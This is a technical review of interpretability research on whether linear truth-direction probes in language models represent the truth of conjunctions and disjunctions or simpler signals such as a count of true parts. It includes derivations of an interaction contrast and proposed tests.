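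The closest published experiment with detailed results uses separate sentences instead of compounds. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) asked whether a premise's position along a truth direction affects where the model places a later statement, the hypothesis, along the same direction. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest days. The prompt describes premises such as "December is during the winter for New York" as correct or incorrect, then does the same for an answer to the question. A correct answer follows from the premises, and a wrong one contradicts them.

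An experiment on Llama-2-13B shifted the premises' activations from true towards false in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop after it. The probe then assigned up to about ten percentage points less probability to hypotheses that followed from the premises, and more to hypotheses that the premises contradicted. Directions from logistic regression had smaller effects than mass-mean directions or directions from a new variant of CCS, which requires the activations for opposite answers to be mirror images of each other.

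The opposite signs are the best part of this evidence. When a premise was made to seem false, Schouten and colleagues saw the statements it contradicted become more probable, so the relation between the sentences made a difference. Without this result, the effect could be explained by the kind of text that models learn from. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small one-layer model to show how truth directions can arise when true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. Tracking whether earlier statements were true helps a model trained on such text predict what comes next. Making a premise seem false should then make every later statement seem less true, including those the premise contradicts.

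The same rival explanation, that falsehood spreads from one part to the next, is hardest to rule out with conjunctions, because it and composition both predict that making the first part seem false will lower the verdict on an "and" statement. Disjunctions with a true second part are a better test. Making "Paris is in France" seem false should leave the verdict on "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Germany" unchanged under composition, but would lower it if falsehood spread.

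The ten-point effect is also modest for a shift as large as the whole gap between the average true and average false statement. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, adding an affirmed premise that entailed a hypothesis raised the hypothesis's probability from 0.50 to 0.86, according to a mass-mean probe trained with premises present. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but it suggests that much of a premise's influence does not pass through the truth direction.

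Schouten and colleagues also found that irrelevant text moved the probes. They replaced the letters of a premise with random characters, or used a premise that annotators had rejected as irrelevant. For a logistic regression probe trained without premises, at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B, these changes had 0.89 and 0.85 times the effect of the real premise. Training with premises reduced the figures to 0.43 and 0.56. If random characters can shift the next sentence along a truth direction, the first half of a compound may shift the second half regardless of what the first half asserts.

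The probes also handled denied premises poorly. For hypotheses that followed from a premise, the logistic regression probe trained without premises gave an average probability of 0.50 when the hypothesis appeared alone, 0.75 after the prompt called the premise correct, and 0.61 after it called the premise incorrect. The model might have relied on its own knowledge that the premise was true, but that would not explain the results for statements about pictures it could not see. For those, a similar probe at layer 13 gave an average of 0.67 after affirmed premises and 0.75 after denied ones. Schouten and colleagues suspect that this probe had partly learned a statistical pattern in that dataset, where the wording of a hypothesis helps predict its label.

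### Changing two things together

Some effects of composition should appear only when two things change at once. If both parts of a conjunction are false, making only one true leaves the conjunction false, but making both true should change the verdict to true. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, ran an experiment with this structure on negation.

Their prompts gave an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false, or cannot be determined. They hypothesize that the model represents whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether they have the same polarity, meaning that both affirm the event or both deny it. The claim is true if the polarities match and false if they differ, but only when the sentences describe the same event.

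Doan and colleagues started with prompts about different events, for which the right answer is "cannot be determined". They then replaced two 64-dimensional components of the activations at the end of the claim, using a match from one prompt and a polarity relation from another. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave the intended answer.

| Model | Intended answer | Better of the two single changes | Both changes |
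|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | true | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | false | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | true | 2.8 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | false | 0.7 | 92.3 |

Neither change does much alone, but together they usually produce the intended answer. The same pattern for a conjunction with two false parts would be strong evidence that the model combines the truth values of the parts.

However, the polarity component did not keep a fixed meaning. Doan and colleagues also took it from prompts with the same polarity relation and copied it into prompts about matching events, which should have left the answer unchanged. The answer stayed the same in 85.5 to 98.4 per cent of cases when the events in the source prompt also matched, but in only 0.1 to 13.5 per cent when they didn't. The experiment therefore shows that the two components interact, but not that the model multiplies two stable values. Similarly,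 a direction for the truth of "Paris is in France" could change its role when the sentence becomes half of a compound.

The components also became harder to isolate at later tokens. On the least favourable control, swaps aimed at the polarity of a single sentence had the intended effect in 68 to 88 per cent of cases at the end of the claim, but in 13 to 52 per cent at the token just before the answer. If compounds work similarly, the truth of each part may be easiest to isolate soon after the model reads that part and much harder to isolate by the time the model answers.

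### Whether correct parts give a correct whole

Even a model that evaluates both parts correctly may fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies questions that take two steps, such as finding the country a landmark is in and then that country's capital. It confirms that current models still have a "compositionality gap", meaning that a model that can do each step separately may not be able to do both in sequence. The gap could be smaller or larger for "and" and "or" statements, because evaluating them requires combining the truth values of two parts rather than using the result of one step in the next.

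We can use the accuracies that Long and colleagues measured to estimate roughly how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would label compounds by combining its judgements of the parts. Suppose it judged each part as accurately as it judges single affirmative statements, made errors independently and equally often on true and false parts, and applied the truth table perfectly. With the mix of true and false parts in their data, it would correctly label about 96 per cent of conjunctions and the same share of disjunctions.

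The model labelled 93.1 per cent of the conjunctions correctly, close to the estimate, but only 53.1 per cent of the disjunctions. Errors about the parts can account for very little of that shortfall. So even if a probe read both halves of a disjunction correctly from this model's activations, applying "or" to the two readings would often give a different label from the model's.

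## The view that probes read something simpler than the truth of the compound

A probe can separate true compounds from false ones even if nothing in the model represents the truth of the whole sentence. Sceptics argue that probes' success on compounds does not rule this out, and the make-up of the standard datasets supports them more than the published scores suggest.

### Properties that coincide with truth

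The general argument comes from Levinstein and Herrmann, who in 2023 tested whether probes remain accurate on negated statements. They trained small neural networks as probes on activations from LLaMA-30B, using statements about animals, companies, chemical elements and other topics. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data. On negated versions of those facts, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that matched truth in the training data but not in sentences that differed even slightly.

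They doubt that better data can fully solve this. Training a probe requires labels, so researchers have to use statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes. Such statements tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online or being accepted by the scientific community. A dataset that separated truth from all of these properties would have to include disputed or ambiguous claims, for which nobody has reliable labels.

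Compounds are of limited help in telling whether a probe reads truth or another property, such as being easy to check online. If "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Germany" are both easy to check, so is the sentence that joins them. A test on compounds can separate the two properties only if the other property combines differently from truth, or if some of the parts have one property without the other. Well-known facts about cities rarely meet either condition.

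In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require a technique for measuring a model's beliefs to work on compound sentences. If it measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also work when "and" joins the two sentences, and give the same result in either order. But they don't think accuracy and coherence are enough, because properties like "most Westerners believe this" can come close to satisfying both.

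### What two simple probes would score

The standard balanced datasets let us calculate what a probe would score if it read something simpler than the truth of the whole statement. As Long and colleagues describe, the parts are independent, and each is true with probability 0.707 in conjunctions and 0.293 in disjunctions. The table gives the resulting mix of statements and the scores of two hypothetical probes, one that detects only whether the last part is true and one that counts true parts.

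| Truth of the parts | Share of conjunctions | Share of disjunctions | Score from the last part | Score from counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 50.0% | 8.6% | 1 | 2 |
| true, false | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0 | 1 |
| false, true | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1 | 1 |
| false, false | 8.6% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |

Probes may be reading only the truth of the last part, since most of them read the activation right at the end of it. On conjunctions, a probe that did this would be wrong only when the first part is false and the last is true, which is 20.7 per cent of cases, so its accuracy would be 79.3 per cent. On disjunctions, it would be wrong only when the first part is true and the last is false, which also gives an accuracy of 79.3 per cent.

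A probe that reads only the last part has an AUROC of 0.586 + 0.414/2 = 0.793 on both sets, the same as a probe that reads only the first part. Swapping the two parts of each sentence would detect this probe, because its score for a compound with one true part depends on which part comes last.

The counting probe does much better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both sets. Its accuracy is also 100 per cent if the cutoff is each set's average score. With the cutoff used for single statements, halfway between 0 and 1, it would still classify every disjunction correctly but only 58.6 per cent of conjunctions. The probe needs the model to represent whether each part is true, so it is compatible with that half of the composition view.

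The two parts don't need equal weight either. Any score that gives each part positive weight ranks both sets perfectly. With the cutoff at the average, accuracy stays at 100 per cent until one part has more than about 2.4 times the weight of the other, then drops to 79.3 per cent. Imperfect results don't rule out counting, since a probe that misclassified 5 per cent of the parts at random and counted the rest correctly would have an AUROC of about 0.94 on both sets.

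### From two facts to longer lists

Poulis and colleagues tested how far a truth direction extends beyond simple facts. They wrote six kinds of statement about where cities are, each harder to judge than the last.

| Task | What the statement involves | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | one negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
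| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |

Poulis and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each task and layer, they trained a separate logistic regression probe on activations at the final full stop, using 70 per cent of the statements. They then measured each probe's AUROC on the remaining statements and on the other tasks.

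In all four models, probes transferred well among single facts, negations and conjunctions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, a probe trained on single facts at layer 25 also worked on negations and conjunctions. Conjunctions had the most prominent truth direction of the six tasks at that layer. It accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 17 per cent for single facts and about 1 per cent for the five-city lists.

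Transfer fell sharply once the statements required counting. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Probes trained and tested on two-city lists were almost perfect, but performance dropped at three cities and changed little more at four or five.

Poulis and colleagues point out that a model can judge the two-city lists in F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country named. F3 is therefore close to a conjunction in different words. The paper describes the F3 results inconsistently. One passage excludes F3 from the drop in transfer from single facts, while others group it with F4 and F5 as tasks where transfer stays low.

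A probe could produce much of this pattern by reading only a running total of how many city–country pairs match. In a conjunction, more matches always make the statement more likely to be true. In "Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany", a third match makes the statement false, so the total has to be compared with the number stated. A probe that read only the total would therefore transfer to conjunctions but do little better than guessing on five-city lists.

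Results on negated statements help show at which layers a probe could be reading a total of matching pairs. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for single facts ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, as a signal for matching pairs would. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance, against about 10 per cent for the general truth direction. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and after that the general direction dominated. A total of matching pairs is therefore a good candidate in early layers but a poor one at layer 25, where the same kind of probe handled negation correctly. A total of true parts remains possible at any layer.

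### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most of these results come from statements presented on their own. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the activations at the end of this prompt.

For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. At certain layers, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on single facts and negations when the question was present. Several differently worded questions produced closely aligned directions.

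Asking the model for a judgement improved some kinds of transfer. Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52". Without the question, a probe for sums with one operation had a mean AUROC of 0.96 across single facts, negations and conjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. With the question, this rose to 1.0, and a probe for sums with two operations, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low however they phrased the prompt. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly in the opposite direction, from counting tasks to simpler facts.

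In the control prompts, replacing the question with a nonsense sentence or an instruction to read the statement moved the directions less and did not improve transfer as much. Keeping the question but removing "Answer" left the directions close to those for statements on their own. The cue to reply therefore seems to matter as well as the question, which suggests that the prompted probes partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

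A stronger objection, according to the sceptics, is that one model has two nearly perpendicular directions that both separate true conjunctions from false ones. Accurate classification can't establish which of them, if either, represents the truth of the sentence. A defender of the shared-direction view could reply that the model represents truth in one place while processing the sentence and moves it elsewhere to answer, but would then have to give up the claim that a single direction represents truth regardless of the prompt.

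### A signal for reliable text

Ravfogel and colleagues give a more specific account of how a truth direction could arise without any understanding of "and". Their toy model trains on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a country's capital followed by "Paris". A hidden variable T determines whether both attributes are correct, which happens with probability ρ, or both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that infers T from the first statement reduces its average loss on the second attribute by the entropy of T, which peaks at one bit when ρ = 0.5.

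The model works out T by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. In an idealised version, a subject x and its stated attribute y together contribute the vector

−α₁e(x) + α₂e(x\*) + β₁u(y\*) − β₂u(y)

Here y\* is the correct attribute for x, and x\* is the subject for which y would be correct. The vectors e represent subjects, the vectors u represent predicted attributes, and all the coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, x\* = x and y\* = y, so the terms partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length. Because the vector for a true statement is shorter, rescaling amplifies its prediction for the next attribute and makes the model more confident in what it has memorised. Rescaling also makes true and false statements linearly separable, which they are not beforehand.

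In a version with trainable embeddings and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Larger models show some of the expected behaviour. When a factual sentence followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, Llama-3-8B gave the correct completion a probability 4.55 times lower. Shifting the model's activations towards "true" tended to raise that probability.

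Such a signal could easily be mistaken for "and". In the toy world, one wrong attribute proves that the sequence is unreliable, while two correct ones make it almost certainly reliable. The ideal estimate of T after two statements is therefore high if both are true and zero otherwise, which matches the pattern of the truth table for "and" even though the text contains no connective. Used as a probe on the standard datasets, this estimate would have an AUROC of 1.0 on conjunctions but only 0.586 on disjunctions, because it would rank a true disjunction above the false ones only if both its parts were true. That holds for 17.2 per cent of true disjunctions, and the rest would tie with the false ones.

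In real text, though, reliable authors sometimes make mistakes and unreliable ones sometimes get things right. If statements are independent once we know how reliable the text is, each true statement raises the log-odds of reliability by a fixed amount, and each false one lowers them by a fixed amount. The estimate of reliability then depends only on the number of true parts, so it would rank every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one.

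It is less clear that ordinary text gives models much reason to learn this. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. The chance that two events from one article were both marked as not having happened was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. But an accurate article can report that something did not happen, so this is only indirect evidence that false claims cluster. The toy experiments gave both statements in a pair the same hidden reliability, so they don't show how the signal would respond to a true statement joined to a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

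### Statements that are neither true nor false

If a probe measured only truth, it should not classify a statement as true or false when the model has no basis for judging it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They count such statements as neither true nor false for the model. They tested 16 open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets, which covered city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

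One probe they tested was a version of the mass-mean probe that could answer "neither". It used held-out examples to find the range of scores in which its true-or-false answers were about 90 per cent accurate, and classified statements outside that range as neither true nor false. On word definitions in the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, it identified only 7 per cent of the "neither" statements and classified the rest as true or false.

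The model nevertheless contained the information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for true, false and "neither" statements, each to distinguish one class from the rest, and let them use every token instead of only the last. A classifier combining these probes identified almost all the "neither" statements in the same test. The signal for "neither" often appeared in earlier layers than the signals for true and false, perhaps because early layers respond to unfamiliar combinations of tokens.

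This supports the sceptics up to a point. A high score from an ordinary truth probe does not guarantee that the model has any information about the statement, let alone that the statement is true. But a probe trained on true and false statements is not trained to place a third kind between them, so it may still track truth well for real cities even though it fails on invented ones.

Probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on statements about cities generalised poorly. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these probes averaged 0.62 on medical treatments and 0.63 on word definitions, while probes trained on word definitions averaged 0.90 on cities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suspect that probes trained on cities also pick up signals specific to places. This is a more direct concern for research on compounds, because the conjunctions in the studies by Poulis and colleagues and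 by Marks and Tegmark are all about cities.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave conjunctions to future work, but their third category, "neither", suggests a useful experiment. Under Stephen Kleene's three-valued rules, "Paris is in Italy and Staakess is in Marbate" is false whatever the truth value of its second part, whereas "Paris is in France and Staakess is in Marbate" is undetermined. If a model represents the truth of the whole sentence, its signal should be "false" for the first and "neither" for the second, even though both end with the same words.

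### What the successes on conjunctions rule out

Defenders of truth directions can reply that the directions did transfer to conjunctions, both for Bao and colleagues and in all four models that Poulis and colleagues studied. The simplest explanations can't account for some of these results. The probe trained on sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 across single facts, negations and conjunctions. Its AUROC on conjunctions would be lowest if it ranked the single facts and negations perfectly, and even then it would be about 3 × 0.96 − 2 = 0.88, well above the 0.793 that a probe could get from the last part alone.

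The same result makes it unlikely that the probe reads a signal specific to places, because sums contain no cities. A general signal for whether a statement ends as expected could cover both "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France", but it would rank negated statements backwards, which would have kept the mean at or below 0.67. A count of true parts fits all of this evidence, since it handles negations correctly and ranks conjunctions perfectly.

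The failure on longer lists may also reflect the limits of what the models can compute more than how they represent truth. Poulis and colleagues reject this explanation because a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, which they take to show that the model can do the task. But 0.82 is far from perfect, and the probe might have reached it by combining the stated number with a rough estimate of how many cities match, even if the model never compared the two. The five-city statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length could affect their results.

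The models' own answers would help decide between these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse them. If a probe trained on single facts fails because the model miscounts, it should still transfer to the five-city statements that the model labels correctly. If the probe reads only the number of matching cities, it should do about as badly on those statements as on the rest.

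## Whether a compound's score is a linear function of its parts

If a probe reads the truth of an "and" statement, changing the truth of one part should change the probe's score only when the other part is true. The shared-direction and composition views both predict this pattern. If the probe instead tracks the number of true parts, the most plausible simpler signal, the change should affect the score equally whether the other part is true or false.

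Accuracy and AUROC cannot distinguish these patterns, but a little algebra shows which measurements could. The derivations below are original to this report rather than taken from the studies.

### Four cases and four terms

As before, let a and b be the truth values of the two parts (1 or 0), and let h be the average activation at the end of compounds with those truth values. Then

h = h₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·w

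(Earlier, b and w stood for a probe's constant and weights. Here the probe's constant is c and its direction is d.)

- h₀ is the average activation when both parts are false. It includes whatever all these compounds share, such as the template and the connective.
- u is the change when only the first part becomes true.
- v is the change when only the second part becomes true.
- w is the further change when both are true, beyond the sum of u and v.

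This formula fits any model exactly, because it has four vectors to match four averages. Solving for w gives w = h(T,T) − h(T,F) − h(F,T) + h(F,F). "And" and "or" statements each have their own set of four vectors.

Only w represents the combination of the two parts. If w is zero, the activation may contain the truth of each part, but only separately. The table shows the terms for some simple signals, where t is the difference between true and false atomic statements.

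| What the activation represents | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of true parts | t | t | 0 |
| Truth of the last part only | 0 | t | 0 |
| Truth of an "and" statement | 0 | 0 | t |
| Truth of an "or" statement | t | t | −t |

In the last row, one true part makes the whole statement true, so w cancels the extra t that a second true part would add. If a model represented the truth of each part as well as the truth of the whole statement, u and v would also have components in other directions.

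### Why similar directions prove little

A close match between the mass-mean directions for conjunctions and atomic statements does not show that the model represents both kinds of truth in the same way, because the match could come entirely from how the model represents the truth of each conjunct.

In the standard balanced sets, a true conjunction has an average activation of h₀ + u + v + w. Among false conjunctions, 41.4 per cent have a true first part, 41.4 per cent have a true second part, and none have both. Their average is therefore h₀ + 0.414(u + v). Subtracting gives the mass-mean direction:

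0.586(u + v) + w

If the activation represents only the number of true parts, then u = v = t and w = 0, so the direction is 1.17t and its cosine similarity with the atomic direction is 1. If the activation represents only the truth of the conjunction, then u = v = 0 and w = t, and the cosine similarity is also 1.

Values slightly below 1 are no easier to interpret. Suppose u = v = t and w is at right angles to t, so that a probe trained on atomic statements cannot detect the combination. The cosine similarity would still be 0.92 if w were half as long as t, and 0.76 if w were as long as t.

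For balanced disjunctions, the same calculation gives 0.586(u + v) + 0.172w. The weight on w is smaller because only 17.2 per cent of true disjunctions have two true parts.

### Classifying "and" and "or" by addition

Counting true parts requires a different cutoff for each connective, so a probe that classified both kinds of compound correctly with a single cutoff might seem to show that the model had applied the connective. It would not. Let o be 1 for "or" and 0 for "and", and call a statement true when

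a + b + o > 1.5

For "and" statements, the sum is 2 when both parts are true, 1 when one is, and 0 when neither is. For "or" statements, the sums are 3, 2 and 1 in the same cases. The rule therefore gets all eight cases right without any interaction between the parts, or between the parts and the connective.

A probe trained on compounds could easily learn this rule if the activation contains the three signals separately. A probe trained on atomic statements has no connectives in its training data, so it would follow the rule only if "or" statements happened to lie further along its direction than "and" statements, by about the distance that one true part adds. This is plausible because an "or" statement is weaker than the matching "and" statement and so more likely to be true.

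Marks (2024) argues in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that a model with linear representations of two features automatically has linear representations of their "and" and their "or". One reply to the post gives a counterexample. If each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and counts as present above 0.5, no straight line separates the cases where both are present from the rest. Marks accepts the counterexample but expects real features to form tighter clusters.

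The exception suggests a check, because truth signals probably vary in strength between well-known and obscure facts. If a conjunction's score is the sum of its parts' scores, a strongly true part can compensate for a weakly false one, so some false conjunctions should score higher than true ones. A score that tracks the truth of the whole conjunction should instead be low whenever either part is false.

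### The interaction contrast

To measure w along a probe's direction, take the average score s in each of the four cases and calculate the interaction contrast:

s(T,T) − s(T,F) − s(F,T) + s(F,F)

For a linear probe, s = d·h + c. The contributions of h₀, u, v and the constant all cancel, which leaves d·w. For a score that is 1 when the compound is true and 0 when it is false, the contrast takes these values:

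| Score | Calculation | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of "and" | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | +1 |
| Truth of "or" | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| Truth of exclusive "or" (exactly one part is true) | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −2 |
| Number of true parts, for comparison | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 |

Real scores have no natural unit, so it helps to divide the contrast by s(T,T) − s(F,F). The result is still +1 for "and", −1 for "or" and 0 for addition. (Exclusive "or" needs another unit, because its two scores are equal.)

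The following scores are invented. They describe two probes that both classify every average case correctly with a cutoff of zero.

| First and second part | Adding probe, "and" | Adding probe, "or" | Combining probe, "and" | Combining probe, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| true, false | −0.5 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 2.2 |
| false, true | −0.1 | 1.3 | −1.9 | 2.4 |
| false, false | −2.8 | −1.6 | −2.6 | −2.3 |
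| Interaction contrast | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.9 | −4.1 |
| Contrast ÷ [s(T,T) − s(F,F)] | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.80 |

The adding probe gets its correct answers almost entirely by summing the parts and adding about 1.3 to the score for "or" statements. The combining probe responds to whether the whole statement is true. The two probes would have the same accuracy, and also the same AUROC if individual scores stayed close to these averages.

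The contrast must be computed from raw scores, because the sigmoid can create an interaction that the raw scores don't have. Suppose the scores for "and" are 2, −2, −2 and −6, and those for "or" are all 4 points higher. Both contrasts are zero. After the sigmoid, they are +0.64 and −0.64, much like the contrasts of a model that applies the two connectives.

The contrast could be calculated from existing data. With the usual sampling rule, a set of 1,500 conjunctions contains about 750 with two true parts, 311 with only the first part true, 311 with only the second part true, and 129 with two false parts. If the sentences are independent, the standard error of the contrast is about 0.12 times the spread of scores within a case, so an interaction half as large as that spread would be easy to detect.

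### Tests that would decide

The most direct test keeps the parts the same and swaps the connective. Replacing "and" with "or" changes the compound's truth value only when exactly one part is true. In the invented example, the swap raises the combining probe's score by 4.3 in both mixed cases and by only 0.3 in the other two. The same swap raises the adding probe's score by 1.1 to 1.5 in all four cases.

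The standard datasets do not allow this comparison sentence by sentence, because most of their conjunctions use different parts from their disjunctions. A matched set would need to join every pair of parts with both "and" and "or", and to cover all four combinations of truth values.

Researchers should also report results separately for each of the four combinations of true and false parts. A pooled score combines the case where both parts are false, which almost any signal classifies correctly, with the two cases where only one part is true, in which "and" and "or" give different truth values. Separate averages would reveal a probe that relies mostly on one part, since its scores for those two cases would differ.

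Exclusive "or" is a stricter test because no sum of the parts can classify all four cases correctly. In a sum, s(T,F) + s(F,T) always equals s(T,T) + s(F,F). Correct classification would require s(T,F) and s(F,T) to be above the cutoff and s(T,T) and s(F,F) to be below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal. If all four cases are equally common, a sum can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.5 however the parts are weighted.

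The wording matters because English speakers use "either … or" both inclusively and exclusively. "Exactly one of these statements is true" avoids the ambiguity. The two-city lists from Poulis and colleagues could be adapted for this. With two cities listed, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" is equivalent to "and", and replacing 2 with 1 would make it an exclusive "or".

Their five-city lists are a weaker version of the same test. A sum cannot detect whether the stated number is correct if false statements overstate and understate it equally often, but it could do fairly well if most of them err in one direction. The AUROC of 0.82 for a probe trained on these lists might therefore reflect either some interaction or an imbalance in the false statements.

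### Exclusive-or features that models do not seem to need

Marks found that models represent the exclusive "or" of arbitrary pairs of features, after setting out to show that they don't. This makes exclusive "or" a less clean test, because models may represent it even when the task doesn't require it.

He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not". He then trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer-14 activations at the final full stop. One probe was trained to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This information has no obvious use in the model, yet the probe classified held-out statements almost perfectly. Results were similar for other pairs of features, such as whether a passage ended with "true" or "false" and whether the word after that was "banana" or "shed".

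When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not" separately, but they detected the exclusive "or" of the two no more accurately than a probe for a simple "or" would. Training therefore seems to matter. Commenters on the post pointed out that each city appeared in several statements, so the training and test sets weren't independent. Marks agreed and repeated the true/banana experiment with 10,000 passages as a check.

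The effect may not be universal. One commenter tried a similar experiment on an internal model, using the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but the probe for their exclusive "or" reached at most 75 per cent, which predicting with a plain "or" can also achieve. The commenter reported low confidence in this result.

Another reply is that such features may arise from interference. The attention heads and neurons that compute one feature also help compute others, so a model may represent "Alice:" slightly differently when "not" is present. If the difference is systematic, w is non-zero, and a probe can detect the difference even if the model never uses it.

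*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how this can happen in a toy network. The network had 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time, and had to compute "and" for every pair. It had one layer of 1,000 neurons, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative, followed by a linear readout. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, apparently at random.

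For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore form four groups. The table shows the approximate output of a neuron in each group, using Newgas's illustrative weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and ignoring the other inputs.

| First and second input | Both weights positive (A) | Only the first positive (B1) | Only the second positive (B2) | Both negative (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
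| off, on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| on, off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| on, on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". Because the four columns are linearly independent, other combinations of the same neurons give any other truth table, including exclusive "or". A linear probe could therefore find exclusive "or" even though the network was never trained on it.

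Newgas notes that the readout for exclusive "or" needs much larger weights than the readout for a single input. Its weight vector is about 2.4 times as long, going by the weights listed in the paper. Training that penalises large weights will therefore usually favour the single-input readout, which may explain why probes generalise at all. Marks's truth probe transferred well in practice, although he had worried that a probe trained only on "Alice:" statements would pick up truth and its exclusive "or" with "Alice:" equally, and then fail on "Bob:" statements.

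When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on at once, the toy network sometimes learned to output roughly 0.4(a + b) for each pair, especially if it had few neurons. This sum has an interaction contrast of zero, even though the network was trained only to compute "and".

These results still conflict somewhat. "And" can also be read from a toy network whose first layer stays at random values, whereas exclusive "or" could not be read from Marks's shuffled LLaMA. The difference may be due to Newgas's inputs, which are sparse and free of noise.

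The size of an activation also limits how many combinations of features it can represent. A mathematical reply to Marks's post implies that an activation needs at least 2^(n/2) numbers to make every exclusive-or combination of n features linearly readable, so a vector of 4,096 numbers could do this for at most about 24 features. Combinations of only two features require far fewer numbers, so this limit doesn't rule out accidental interactions between the parts of a compound.

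So for compounds, successfully training a new probe to detect exclusive "or" is only weak evidence that the model combined the parts to judge the sentence. A better test fixes the direction in advance, using atomic statements, and then measures the contrast along it. There is no particular reason for accidental interference to line up with that direction, let alone to be positive for "and" and negative for "or".

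### Negation as a comparison

Published results on negation are evidence that a truth direction can represent an interaction. Let a be 1 if the city and country in a statement match, and let n be 1 if the statement contains "not". The statement is true when exactly one of a and n is 1, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia", so its truth is the exclusive "or" of the two.

If a statement's score were a sum of contributions from its parts, a matching pair would raise the score by the same amount with or without "not", so false statements would score above true ones among either the affirmative or the negated statements. Yet at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the single-fact probe that Poulis and colleagues trained ranked both kinds well. By that layer, the model must have combined the match with the negation and placed the result along the direction it uses for single facts. It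 could in principle combine the parts of "and" and "or" statements in the same way.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) is a useful model for reporting such results. The study put each fact into four forms (true or false, affirmative or negated) and computed a separate truth direction for each polarity in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they were partly opposed. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones.

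Subtracting the negated truth direction from the affirmative one gives an interaction vector with the same form as w: affirmative true − affirmative false − negated true + negated false. Vicidomini also looked for the main direction in the differences between true and false statements, without using polarity labels. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the interaction vector and 0.157 with the general truth direction. If the affirmative and negated truth directions were equally long, the interaction vector would be about 1.6 times as long as their sum. Interactions in activations can evidently be large, and the average activations of the four groups are enough to find them.

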